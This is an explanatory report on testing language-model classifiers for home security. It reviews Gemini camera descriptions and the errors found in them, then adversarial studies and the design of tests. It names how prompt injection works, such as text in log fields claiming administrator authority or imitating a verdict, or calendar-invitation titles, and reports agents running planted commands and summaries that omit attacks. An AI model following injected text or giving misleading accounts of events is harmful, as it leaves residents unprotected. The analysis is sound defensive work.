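The most serious case came from another home, where Tuohy tested the system for 72 hours for The Verge, a technology news site, and described the results in *I let Gemini watch my family for the weekend*. Many of the notifications were ordinary, such as "Jenni cuts a pie", but Tuohy also reports that the AI sometimes described things that weren't there. According to 9to5Google's account of the test, the homeowner walked past a camera with a shotgun and the description called it a "garden tool". The system also would not name a knife. It may have failed to recognise the weapons, or Google may have designed it to avoid mentioning them. Either way, an owner who read only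 the text would have had no reason to open the clip.

Even a correct description would not have shown whether there was any danger, since the person with the shotgun lived there.

Another reviewer, in *Gemini in Google Home Keeps Mistaking My Dog for a Cat*, found that alerts about couriers were fairly accurate, although alerts sometimes reported that a person had walked up the stairs when they had only passed on the pavement. The extra detail made correct alerts more useful, but it also introduced errors that the older alert, "Person seen", would have avoided.

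### Summaries of the day

Single alerts mislabeled the same reviewer's dog as a cat, and so did the Home Brief, which described "a white cat" walking into the living room early in the morning. The reviewer at 9to5Google also found that the problems with single alerts carried over into the summaries, which were overconfident and too long. *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, by Ryan Whitwam of the technology site Ars Technica, takes its title from the first summary he received. Whitwam had the cameras there to keep an eye on his dogs.

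These cases show that errors reach the summaries, but not how often, or whether summaries contain more errors than the alerts do. There is good reason to expect more errors in the summaries if the software writes them from the descriptions.

One reason is simple accumulation. If a share e of descriptions are wrong, and a summary draws on n of them, then:

```
P(at least one wrong description) = 1 - (1 - e)^n
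```

With an invented error rate of 5 per cent and 20 events a day, 64 per cent of daily summaries would draw on at least one false description. The formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice they would tend to cluster, because a dog that looks like a cat at eight o'clock will probably look like one at nine, so fewer daily summaries would be affected.

Selecting which events to include in a summary probably does more damage. A summary has to leave most events out, and a sensible one keeps the unusual ones. False descriptions are often unusual because they are false. Suppose a camera records 40 clips of a dog and the model describes one of them as a deer. Only 2.5 per cent of the descriptions are wrong, but a summary that reads "The dog rested for most of the day. Unexpectedly, a deer entered the room" is half wrong.

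The second round of writing can also introduce new errors. "A person opened the gate" at 14:10 and "a person stood at the back door" at 14:25 might become "a person opened the gate and went to the back door", though the descriptions don't establish that it was the same person. A model that had only the text could not check the video. A summary of door and motion events could contain the same error, because two people can trigger the same sequence of events as one person.

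A summary could remove errors, because a program with the whole day's descriptions has evidence that no single clip provides. For example, 39 dogs make it very likely that the deer was also a dog. The word "unexpectedly" in Whitwam's summary suggests that the model had the information to treat a deer as improbable, but it used this to make the event sound more interesting, although it was a reason to doubt the description.

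### What Google has changed

The reviews date from the first weeks of the service, and Google has since worked on several of the faults they describe. On 24 November 2025 it shortened the Home Brief and stopped describing events in which the camera detected only generic motion. In December it announced that the system could better tell cats from dogs at a distance, identify animals' colours in poor light, and describe people whose faces the camera could not see. In April 2026 it removed clutter from the descriptions. Since June, owners have been able to tell the system the names and types of their pets, which is the kind of household context a sensor classifier also needs.

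According to Sharma, the November 2026 update also made Activity Zones, the parts of the picture where movement should trigger alerts, more precise on the newest wired cameras. This should reduce false notifications about passing cars. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, reports fixes in the same month for failed live streams and missing event thumbnails on older cameras. Those faults matter for reliability because an owner can't check a description against a picture that doesn't load.

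Some changes fix one problem but can cause another. Dropping descriptions of generic motion makes the timeline clearer, but an intruder whom the camera fails to recognise as a person would get no description. The notes that Droid Life reprinted also describe a new feature that recognises familiar people by their clothing when their faces are not visible. This may reduce wrong identifications, as Google expects, but it could also put a resident's name on a stranger in a similar coat.

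Google describes all of these changes as improvements in its release notes but gives no error rates from before or after. The service has probably improved since the reviewers tried it, but nobody outside Google can tell by how much.

### Alert fatigue and the record of burglar alarms

People who get many alerts that need no response gradually stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Before Gemini arrived, the reviewer with the dog was already dismissing most "Person seen" notifications because they usually meant somebody was walking past the house. The new alerts read "Person walks by", which gave the reviewer "greater confidence to dismiss those".

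That reviewer treats the sentence as a "normal" label. If somebody tries the gate and the alert reads "Person walks by", the owner misses the incident, even though the alert would count as a success in a tally of notifications. Better wording can therefore make alerts less annoying and also lead people to check fewer of them, which is good only if the wording is reliable. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial similarly tended to accept a reassuring verdict.

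Conventional burglar alarms are also unreliable, but their errors are much better documented. By Sampson's count, well over nine in ten calls are false. Police can produce such figures because each call is recorded and investigated. When a phone shows "Person placing package on porch", nobody records whether the alert was correct.

The police figures can't serve as a benchmark for AI descriptions either. They cover alarm calls, which are requests for officers to attend a possible crime, while most camera descriptions concern everyday things such as dogs, cars and dinner. A fair test would compare the outcomes of police calls from monitored alarms with and without AI descriptions. Connected Life could in principle supply that data.

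Descriptions could plausibly help an operator cancel a call when a resident has just walked into the kitchen and tripped a sensor. But a wrong identification would do the most harm at this step, since it could lead the operator to cancel a call about a real intruder. An operator who watches the clip has the kind of support that Seattle's police now require before they send officers, while one who reads only the description has a model's account of the clip.

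### How much the reviews can establish

Reviewers have an advantage over most experimenters because they know what happened in their homes. Whitwam points out that people may overlook an AI's mistakes on other subjects but notice mistakes about their own daily lives. Participants in the explanation surveys didn't know what had happened in the homes they read about.

The reviews are otherwise weak evidence of how often the system is right. They cover a few technology journalists' households for days or weeks. They also report memorable examples, and an alert about a deer in the family room is more likely to get into an article than another correct description of a dog. 9to5Google doesn't say how many descriptions its reviewer received, so the errors it lists could be a tenth of them or a hundredth.

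Missed incidents are even harder to count. An owner can recognise a false description by watching the clip, but an event the system missed will go unnoticed unless somebody already knows about it or watches all the footage. The reviewers describe no break-ins, so their articles provide almost no evidence about recall for the events that matter most to a security service. Even a much larger trial might include very few break-ins.

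Google is in a better position to measure errors, because its app asks users to give each description a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those ratings would cover far more homes than any review, but they would come only from users who chose to respond, and they would miss events that the system never described.

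## Tests with false or hostile input

Most of the errors described so far happen by accident. GPT-5 missed about three in ten anomalous snapshots on SmartBench, and a household worried about ordinary faults could use that figure as a rough estimate of the chance that any given fault will be missed. A burglar, however, can choose what the classifier reads. If the missed cases share a feature, someone who knows that feature can reproduce it every time, and the average miss rate no longer applies to those events.

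An attacker could tamper with the sensor events, hide instructions in text that reaches the prompt, or corrupt the examples the classifier learns from. Researchers have tested each of these attacks, but mostly in small laboratories and rarely on classifiers of household sensor events.

### Forged, delayed and missing events

*Anomaly Detection Based on Behavior Feature Correlation for IoT Systems* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a home that automatically opens two windows when the temperature is above 28 °C and someone is home. An attacker gets the windows to open while the house is empty by sending two false reports, one of 29 °C and one that a resident is present.

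A detector that has learned the residents' habits can catch this, because they arrive through the door and the log has no door event. If the attacker also forges a door opening, the log could also have come from an ordinary homecoming on a warm day, so "normal" would be a reasonable label for a language model to give. A hall camera that the attacker doesn't control would help more than a better model.

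Lu and colleagues built a detector that groups events into behaviours, such as cooking or leaving home, and checks whether one plausibly follows another. They trained it on three simulated days of one person's life in a testbed with 28 devices, then added false events, lost events and failed commands. The detector had a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 94 per cent, compared with 48 and 22 per cent for HAWatcher. These percentages are consistent with a test of 49 anomalies, of which the new detector found 46 and HAWatcher found 11. The researchers concentrated on anomalies that connect distant events, which they had designed their detector to find. They describe two cases in detail, but neither is the forged homecoming.

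Genuine messages can also mislead if they arrive late. In *IoT Phantom-Delay Attacks*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues tested 50 popular devices in 2022. An attacker who controlled one device on a home's Wi-Fi network could delay other devices' event messages, in some cases for hours, without causing a timeout alert. All 50 devices were vulnerable, even though the messages were encrypted and arrived unaltered. If the back door's 02:47 message arrived at 07:05 and the hub recorded only the arrival time, the classifier's input would show the door opening at 07:05. Google, Ring and SimpliSafe acknowledged the problem and were working on it, so newer devices may be less vulnerable.

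An attacker can also block messages. According to *Signal Jammers Silence Store Alarms Ahead of Holidays, Security Experts Say*, a report in the jewellery trade publication JCK, criminal gangs increasingly use devices that jam mobile signals. In a log, a jammed motion sensor looks the same as one in an empty room.

Language models handle unreliable devices poorly even when nobody is attacking. For *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 50 failure scenarios, including power cuts, emergencies and conflicting sensor readings, and checked each one. They tested six other models on 25 of the scenarios, using four methods that ranged from a single prompt to an agent that reviews its own mistakes. F1 scores, which compared the models' responses with the expected ones, ranged from 33 to 49 per cent. On ordinary requests involving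 several devices, the four best models scored between 77 and 90 per cent.

With only 25 scenarios, most scores are uncertain by eight points or more, which is too much to rank the models. If the ten categories were equally common, only two or three scenarios involved disagreeing sensors, and the paper gives no separate score for them. The scenarios were also faults, so the scores do not measure resistance to attack.

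### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same prompt. Anyone who can write part of the data can therefore try to insert an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. In a smart home, the instruction might be in a device name, an error message or a calendar entry. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes calendar invitations whose titles made Google's Gemini assistant operate a resident's windows, lights and boiler.

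Pandey and Bhujang (2026) report the test most relevant to a classifier in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to label synthetic security logs, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test used 200 logs, 120 of which recorded attacks. They added text to one field of each attack log, choosing fields that a real attacker could write in.

Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. Text that claimed to come from a security administrator and text that imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict were both far more effective. The table shows the success rates of these two methods on the tasks where each worked best, and the average over all methods and tasks.

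| Defence | False authority: attack labelled harmless | Imitated log ending: misleading summary | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and a fixed output format | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the risk because two of the four attack methods hardly ever worked, and an attacker would use one that did. The fixed format had the lowest average but was worse than marked fields alone against false claims of authority. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having only two labels to choose from pushed the model towards "benign", although they describe the format as having three labels.

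Each test included 80 harmless logs to expose any defence that made the model flag everything, but the published tables do not show how many of these logs the model flagged. A defence that made the model flag every log would score well on labelling in this table.

Agents can do more damage because they act on what they read. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models cloud-computing logs and tools for running commands, and the test software intercepted the commands. Each model read 32 logs with planted instructions, five times each. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86 per cent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. When the prompt told the models to report their findings and fix nothing, Llama's rate fell to 30 per cent and no other model's exceeded 2 per cent.

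Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, which contained no planted text. Recognising an attack did not ensure safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 115 of 160 trials but issued other dangerous commands in 31.

### A television, a yoga pose and a real fall

Speech and pictures can mislead a home assistant even without an attacker, for example when a television character says "unlock the door". In a pilot experiment for *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this by acting out and recording 19 scenarios in a home. Several came in pairs, such as a fall and a yoga pose, or a command and somebody talking to themselves.

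In 17 of the scenarios, the system had to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the resident. Carrying out the action was correct in only three, so a program that blocked every action would be right 82.4 per cent of the time.

| System | Wrong actions (of 14) | Correct actions (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking everything | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
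| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Three specialist roles voting | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| One model judging two others' decisions | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The specialists blocked all 17 actions, so their lack of wrong actions is no evidence that they could recognise a misleading scene. Every language-model system failed to raise the alarm for the real fall.

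Zhang and colleagues assumed that the conventional detectors would act in every scene, and did not run them. They calculate that always choosing correctly between these detectors and the vision model would give 94.1 per cent accuracy, and argue that the two therefore complement each other. But always choosing correctly between a program that acts every time and one that blocks every time would give 100 per cent, even though neither looks at the scene. Using a physical sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms may still be a good idea, but the pilot did not test it.

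### Corrupted examples

An attacker who cannot edit the prompt directly might still change the examples a few-shot classifier learns from. Those examples could get their labels from residents dismissing alerts. If a resident dismissed an alert about a stranger testing the back door, that visit could become an example of normal behaviour.

In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025), Mithsara, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models could find false labels. They took movement data from phones and watches and changed the labels, for example from "sitting" to "jogging". They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini to judge whether each label was false and suggest the correct one.

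With no examples in the prompt, the models detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the false labels across three datasets. GPT-4 corrected 83 to 97 per cent of those it detected, while the other two corrected at most 32 per cent. With three examples of each activity, all three models detected and corrected 100 per cent of the false labels.

However, every label in the test was false, so a program that always answered "false" would also have detected 100 per cent of them. The paper acknowledges that the experiment could not measure false alarms. The correction scores are better evidence because the models had to identify the real activity, but the published results list only 30 label changes per dataset.

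The perfect scores came with correctly labelled examples, so somebody still has to check those examples, even though the paper presents the method as a way to avoid relying on a trusted dataset. An attacker who could change the examples might mislead the model meant to find the corruption.

Ikbarieh and Aryal (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, altered the reference text that a system retrieves to help a language model explain IoT attacks. Small changes to this text weakened the connection between the observed traffic and the model's account of the attack, and made the model's advice less specific and less practical.

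### A missed intrusion or a flood of false alarms

A burglar may want the classifier to miss a break-in, or to raise so many alarms beforehand that the residents stop responding. The second may be easier because it doesn't require the classifier to make a mistake. If someone rattles the back door every night, the alerts are correct, but the residents may still switch them off.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many errors the attack requires. Suppose hidden text has a one-in-three chance of making a classifier misread an event. An intruder who sets off three sensors and needs the classifier to miss all three events would succeed about 4 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs only one false alarm from three attempts would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. These figures assume the attempts are independent. If the same text tends to work every time or not at all,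 both chances would be closer to one in three.

A missed intrusion can be harder to notice than a flood of alarms, and a fluent explanation can help to hide it. When Pandey and Bhujang tested log summaries without defences, using input that imitated the end of the log, the model never gave an explicit "benign" label. It left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A program that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. In Bono's trial with suspicious emails, professional analysts were much more likely to miss a malicious email when the AI had labelled it safe.

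An explanation can hide signs of tampering even when the label is right. *What's on My Network?* (2025) tested whether a language model could identify home devices despite false names. In one example, the data for a Ring doorbell included a user label identifying it as a smart plug. The model correctly answered "Ring", but explained its answer by saying "all metadata points to Ring hardware". This was wrong because the user label pointed to a smart plug, and a security system should have reported the mismatch.

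None of these studies gives an attack rate for real homes. The 68 per cent figure for false claims of authority is the share of planted texts that worked on one model, and nobody has measured how often people plant such text in homes. PromptShield Home is also very small, and only three of its scenarios involved commands from a screen or loudspeaker. Even if its 14 no-action scenarios were a random sample of home life, a system that took no wrong actions in them could still have a true error rate of up to about 19 per cent.

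### Defences and their limits

Authenticated messages carry a code that only a device with the right secret key can produce. This would stop an outsider from forging the back door event, but not someone who had stolen the key or taken over the sensor. The code also does not prove that the door moved or, as the delay attacks showed, that the message is recent. Including the device's own timestamp in the authenticated message would expose a late arrival. Regular check-in messages would reveal that a sensor had gone silent, but not whether the cause was a jammer or a flat battery.

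Cross-checks compare a reported event with its effects on other sensors. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (Ozmen, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested two such systems, HAWatcher and the program from Birnbach and colleagues. In a studio flat and a patient room, an attacker could evade 71 per cent of the checks. Many events affect the same sensors, so when a television brightens a room, a light sensor may seem to confirm a false report that a lamp is on.

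Additional checks on combinations of events prevented 64 per cent of these evasions against HAWatcher and 40 per cent against the other program. Moving two sensors in each room prevented the rest. These results assume that the attacker does not control the sensors used for checking. *Haunted house*, another study of cross-checks, also considers an attacker who can alter live sensor data. Ozmen and colleagues acknowledge that no comparison between sensors will help if the attacker can forge every reading.

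A fixed output format stops a model from writing arbitrary text or commands, but the model can still choose the wrong label from the list. Results from Pandey and Bhujang show that marking untrusted text also gives only partial protection. Filters that look for hidden instructions did worse in Shah's test. Of four commercial and open-source filters, one did not inspect this kind of input, two each caught one of the 32 planted instructions, and one caught none. The filters detected the same instructions outside a log, so the surrounding log text seems to have disguised them.

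Separating data from instructions should be easier for household sensors than for network logs, because most sensor values come from a short list. Software can replace device names with neutral codes and reject any door reading other than "open" or "closed", so neither field can contain an instruction. An attacker could still forge an "open" event, and useful context such as calendar entries would still reach the model as free text.

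Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage when other defences fail. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a limited set of functions and an access token that the user could revoke. When they asked it for information from restricted parts of the system, it tried the tools it had and failed to get in. The attempts they describe were informal, and no critical devices were connected. A home classifier could also be prevented from unlocking doors or disarming alarms, but it could still label a break-in "normal".

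## What to test before a classifier is given a security role

Testing should start from the classifier's role, because the harm a wrong label does depends on how the label is used. Labelling a break-in "normal" leaves a gap in the record if the classifier only keeps a diary of the day, but if the label cancels a call to the police, they don't come.

### What each role puts at risk

| Role | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed anomaly |
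|---|---|---|
| Summarising the log | A false entry that somebody may later rely on | The resident has no reason to look at the event |
| Notifying a resident | An interruption, and less attention to the next alert | Nobody checks the door or the leak |
| Triggering a device | Anything from a light coming on to the water going off during a shower | The valve stays open |
| Calling emergency services | A wasted visit, and officers who arrive expecting a burglar | Help comes late or not at all |

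The harm from a missed event also depends on the home's other alarms. A classifier that overlooks smoke does little harm if the smoke alarm still sounds on its own. The same mistake could be fatal if the classifier can silence that alarm, or if the household has thrown it away. Letting a classifier cancel another system's alarm therefore requires at least as much evidence of its reliability as letting it call the police.

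Device actions vary too much to test them all against one standard. Shutting off a stove, as the models in HomeLoop did, is easy to undo. Unlocking the front door because of a smoke event would help a trapped resident, but it would also let in anyone who could forge the event.

### New homes, later dates and realistic rates

The test recordings should come from homes that were not used to write the prompt, choose the solved examples or set the alarm threshold. Within each home, the classifier's history and examples should come from before a fixed date, and the test cases from after it. A random split would put neighbouring windows in both sets, which inflated scores in the network studies. The test period should be long enough to include some visitors and a holiday. Recordings newer than the model are best, since its training text may include older public datasets.

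A tester can measure recall and the false positive rate on a set that is half anomalies, then use the precision formula with the real anomaly rate to convert them into alerts per week. The mix of anomalies also matters, because most homes will have many flat batteries and hardly any burglaries. High average recall could come entirely from detecting flat batteries, so the tester should report recall separately for each kind of event that the role depends on.

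### Simple programs to beat

Each score should be compared with the scores of simpler programs on the same data. A program that flags everything shows how high an F1 score is possible without reading the log. In a home, however, a program that flags nothing is harder to beat. If one snapshot in 1,000 is anomalous, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time and raises no false alarms. A classifier with GPT-5's error rates on SmartBench's snapshots would be better than that program only if the household valued finding one anomaly more than avoiding roughly 80 false alarms.

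A fixed rule is a stronger baseline. "Alert if an outside door opens between 23:00 and 06:30" would catch the back door opening at 02:47, need almost no computing power and provide a true explanation for the alert. The comparison should also include a conventional detector trained on data from the home, such as ARGUS or SmartGuard.

These comparisons are fair only if the programs raise the same number of false alarms. For instance, the tester can adjust each program until it raises one false alarm a month, and then compare recall.

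### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two logs are identical except for one event that changes the correct label. For example, only one log might show motion in the hall at 02:46, or the door might open at 14:47 in one and 02:47 in the other. The classifier gets a point only if it labels both logs correctly. Programs that flag everything or nothing score zero, and random guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

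SmartBench's sequences already come in such pairs, and the error rates that Zou and colleagues published give a rough estimate of the pair scores. If GPT-5's two answers were independent, it would label both sequences correctly in about 38 per cent of pairs. If it gave both sequences the same label as often as its error rates allow, the figure would be 27 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding figures are 20 and 13 per cent.

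The test also needs pairs of logs that differ only in a detail that should not affect the label, such as a bedroom temperature of 19 °C in one log and 20 °C in the other. A classifier that labels the two logs differently is responding to something irrelevant.

### Logs with no answer

Some test logs should be impossible to trace to a single cause. A tester can make these by staging two different events that leave the same record. On one night, somebody opens the back door from outside and doesn't come in. On another, somebody slides the magnet away from the sensor and back while the door stays shut. If the two records match, the right answer to both is "unusual, cause unknown".

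The classifier should give the label and the cause in separate fields, so that it can answer one and abstain on the other. The test must also include logs with enough evidence to identify the cause, such as a low-battery warning followed by silence from the same sensor. Otherwise, a model that always abstained on the cause would get full marks for that field.

### Simulated residents as a source of cases

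Staging events in real homes is slow, but a simulator could produce thousands of them with known causes. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the resident of a simulated room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window. The outdoor weather came from six years of records from a station in Natick, Massachusetts. Every 30 simulated minutes, the model received the time, temperatures and humidity and chose a setting for each device. A program checked ten rules every simulated minute, including that the heater and air conditioner never run together and that the window is shut when nobody is home.

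Without a simulated resident, four of the ten rules were broken in the room, and breaches of every rule became more common when a resident was added. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reproduce the unpredictability of people, but they did not compare the models' choices with those of real residents, and a model's errors about the state of the room will also lead to breaches. The three models, two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2, date from 2023. One of the sample answers in the prompt gives the room's temperature as 0 °C in one sentence and 16 °C in another.

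The experiment looked for flaws in the home's rules and did not test a classifier, but the same method could generate unusual, harmless events for such a test. A simulated resident might come home at 02:47 because of a cancelled flight, or open the door for the dog and forget to shut it. The cause of each simulated event is known, whereas logs from real homes rarely show it. Simulation can't show how often such events happen, so the false positive rate still has to be measured in real homes. Ideally, the model that plays the resident should come from a different developer than the classifier, in case models are more likely to label events as normal when they generated those events themselves.

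### Repeated prompts and hostile input

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Zou and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, but answers can still differ at that setting. If a model flags a certain normal snapshot in one run out of ten, a single test run will usually miss the problem. But a quiet house could produce dozens of nearly identical snapshots in a day, and the model would flag several of them.

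Testers should run each log through the classifier several times, and then again with changes that should not affect the label. They can reword the instructions, list the devices in another order, or ask for "anomalous or normal" instead of "normal or anomalous". They should report the share of logs whose label changes. Updating the model, the prompt or the code that reads the answer can also change the labels, so testers should repeat the tests after each update.

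The hostile tests should cover forged, late and missing events, as well as instructions in every text field that an outsider can write to. The tester should judge the classifier by the success rate of the best attack, not the average. The tester should also rerun the ordinary logs with the defences switched on, to count any false alarms the defences cause.

### Checking an explanation claim by claim

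To test an explanation, the tester can split it into separate claims and check each one against the data that the model received. This is how the sample answer about the back door would do:

| Claim | What the data establishes |
|---|---|
| The back door opened at 02:47 | The sensor reported an opening at that time |
| The household is normally asleep then | True if the household profile is up to date |
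| No motion followed in the kitchen | Only that the kitchen sensor sent nothing |
| Someone may have tried to enter | One possible cause among several |
| They then left | Nothing |

Code can check the times, devices and values in an explanation, but a person needs to check its claims about people and causes. A second language model can do this instead if it is given the log and the tester has compared its ratings with human ones.

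The check has to cover explanations for both false alarms and real anomalies, and report the results separately. If explanations for 300 randomly chosen false alarms contain no invented causes, the rule of three (explained below) gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 100 false-alarm explanations contains one.

### A silent trial

In the last test before the classifier is given a security role, it runs in real homes and records its labels but sends no alerts. The existing alarms stay on. The classifier's mistakes do no harm while the tester counts them, because residents get no false alerts that could lead them to ignore the system.

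Testers still have to establish what really happened. They can ask residents about each flagged event and a random sample of unflagged ones on the same day, while residents remember them, without revealing which were flagged. The unflagged sample will contain few missed anomalies, because true anomalies are rare. To measure recall, testers therefore need to stage events, such as a tap left on or a door opening at night, on dates that the people running the classifier don't know.

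A silent trial can't show how people respond to the alerts, so a classifier that passes should send only notifications at first and control devices only after a further trial. The tester should write down the pass mark before testing starts, because a false alarm is easy to excuse once its harmless cause is known.

### How long the trial has to run

Suppose the household will accept one false alarm a month. At 96 snapshots a day, a 30-day month has 2,880 snapshots, so the false positive rate f can be at most 1 in 2,880, or about 0.035 per cent. The probability of getting through n independent normal snapshots without a false alarm is (1 − f)^n. The trial is long enough when a classifier with exactly this rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

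```
(1 - f)^n = 0.05
n = 3/f, approximately
  = 3 x 2,880
  = 8,640 snapshots, or 90 days
```

Under the rule of three, a classifier that makes no errors in n cases has a true error rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. SmartBench has 1,000 normal snapshots, so a classifier that labelled them all correctly could still have a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, which is two false alarms a week.

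A trial without a single error is a harsh test. A classifier that raises one false alarm every three months is three times better than the target, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of a clean 90 days. A longer trial can allow a few errors and still support the same conclusion:

| False alarms allowed | Length of trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 days |
| 1 | 142 days |
| 2 | 189 days |
| 5 | 315 days |

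The same classifier would pass the longest of these trials 86 per cent of the time. The tester has to choose the length in advance, because extending a trial after each false alarm until the classifier passes gives it extra chances, so the 95 per cent figure no longer holds.

All of these figures assume that snapshots are independent, but neighbouring ones are not. If the four snapshots in each hour always got the same label, 90 days would contain only 2,160 independent tests, and showing a rate of 0.035 per cent per snapshot would take 360 days. If software merged each hour's flags into one alert, the test would again take 90 days, because the household's limit would then apply to merged alerts. But a guest who stays for a week can make the labels on different days dependent too, so 90 days is a minimum.

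The test can be spread over several homes, but an average over them can hide a bad result. If one home in 30 gets a false alarm every night and the others get none, the average is one a month per home. That home may belong to a nurse who works late shifts. The results should include the worst homes as well as the average. Even if none of 30 tested homes has such a problem, up to one home in ten elsewhere could still have it.

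More serious roles need longer trials. The limits in this table are only examples:

| Role | Acceptable false alarms per home | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying a resident | One a month | 90 days |
| Shutting off the water | One a year | 3 years |
| Calling the police | One in ten years | 30 years |

Three months of records from 120 homes could supply the thirty years of data. The last limit allows one false call per home every ten years. If break-ins are equally rare, a classifier that just meets this limit would be wrong in half of its calls, even if it catches every break-in. Conventional burglar alarms do far worse, so a city might reasonably accept a lower standard.

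Testers need a separate sample of anomalies to measure recall. A classifier that catches all of 30 staged anomalies has shown a recall of at least about 90 per cent, and to show 99 per cent it would have to catch all of 300. These figures apply only to the kinds of event that the testers staged. Collecting 30 natural anomalies from one home would take about ten months if one snapshot in 1,000 were anomalous, and probably none of them would be a break-in.

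### Calibration and abstention

A classifier can give a probability with its label, and the household or its software can then decide when to act. Let p be the probability of a real problem, C the cost of acting when there is none, and L the loss that acting prevents when there is one. Acting is worthwhile when:

```
p x L > (1 - p) x C,   that is, when   p > C / (C + L)
```

If shutting off the water needlessly causes £20 of trouble and shutting it off during a leak saves £1,980, the software should close the valve whenever a leak is more than 1 per cent likely. The threshold for calling the police should be higher, because a needless call does more harm relative to the good a justified one does.

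This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10 per cent of the cases given a probability of 10 per cent turn out to be real. The estimate might come from a figure in the model's answer, the probability it assigns to the word "anomaly", or the share of repeated runs that give that label. Testers have to check each kind of estimate against known outcomes.

A classifier calibrated on a balanced test set will not be calibrated in a home, where anomalies are rarer. When half the test set is anomalous, a calibrated score of 90 per cent means that the evidence favours an anomaly by nine to one. If only one snapshot in 1,000 is anomalous in the home, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9 per cent, which is just below the threshold for closing the valve.

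Two thresholds leave room for abstention. In this invented example, a classifier has processed 10,000 snapshots from one home, about 104 days' worth:

| Calibrated probability | Snapshots | True anomalies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9,700 | 1 | Record as normal |
| 1% to 50% | 293 | 4 | "Cannot tell" |
| Above 50% | 7 | 5 | Alert |

A single threshold at 50 per cent would give the household seven alerts, five of them correct, and miss half of the anomalies. Lowering the threshold to 1 per cent would miss only one anomaly but produce 300 alerts, about three a day. Abstaining on the snapshots that fall between the two thresholds keeps the number of alerts at seven and leaves 293 snapshots for another check, such as querying a second sensor or waiting for the next event. The benefit depends on that check, because sending the resident 293 "cannot tell" messages would be no better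 than using the lower threshold.

Any error rate therefore needs the share of abstentions beside it.

### Certified error rates

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, August 2026) applies conformal risk control, a method that uses abstention to keep the rate of wrong automated decisions below a chosen limit. The paper tests six open language models, without fine-tuning, on naming the type of attack behind alerts from three network datasets.

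The method first needs alerts with known answers, here 200. Each gets a score of 1 minus the share of the model's attack probability that went to the right answer, so a high score means the model gave the right answer little weight. For a limit of 5 per cent, the program sorts the scores and takes the 191st smallest as its threshold. For a new alert, it scores every possible attack in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold. If exactly one remains, the program acts on it. If none or several remain, it passes the alert to a human analyst.

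The program can act wrongly only if the right answer scores above the threshold. If new alerts come from the same source as the original 200, that happens at most 5 per cent of the time, averaged over many possible sets of 200.

With the error limit set at 5 per cent, the models handled an average of 83.4 per cent of alerts automatically and correctly. Li tested 72 combinations of model, dataset and limit, each with five random splits of the data. In 65 combinations, the error rate stayed within the limit in every split, and Li considers the other seven consistent with chance variation. Conventional classifiers with the same abstention step did nearly as well as the best language model on each dataset, so the benefit did not depend on using a language model.

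A program can meet this guarantee by rarely or never acting, because the guarantee only limits wrong actions as a share of all alerts. On one dataset, Gemma 2 9B stayed within the limit, with wrong actions on 3.6 per cent of all alerts, but it acted on only about 10 per cent of alerts and was wrong in 36 per cent of those cases. Li therefore also requires the program to act on a minimum share of alerts. If it acts on at least 80 per cent of alerts, and wrong actions are at most 5 per cent of all alerts, then at least 75 per cent of alerts get a correct automatic answer and at most 6.25 per cent of the actions are wrong.

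Li recommends checking three things, in order, before putting a model into use: whether any threshold could let it act often enough, which threshold meets the error limit, and whether the model acts often enough on fresh data. Once it is in use, uncertain cases should go to analysts, and a home would need some substitute for them.

The results do not transfer directly to a home alarm, because the test contained only attacks. The guarantee limits how often the classifier gives a real attack the wrong name, but not how often it raises a false alarm. Someone could apply the method to all snapshots from a home, but a 5 per cent error limit would then allow nearly five wrong labels a day. It would also allow the classifier to miss every anomaly, since far fewer than 5 per cent of snapshots are anomalous. Normal and anomalous snapshots would need separate limits.

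The limit would also have to be far lower, which requires more labelled data. With 200 examples, this method can't set a useful threshold for a limit below 1 in 201, or about one wrong label every two days. A limit of 0.035 per cent would require at least 2,879 labelled snapshots.

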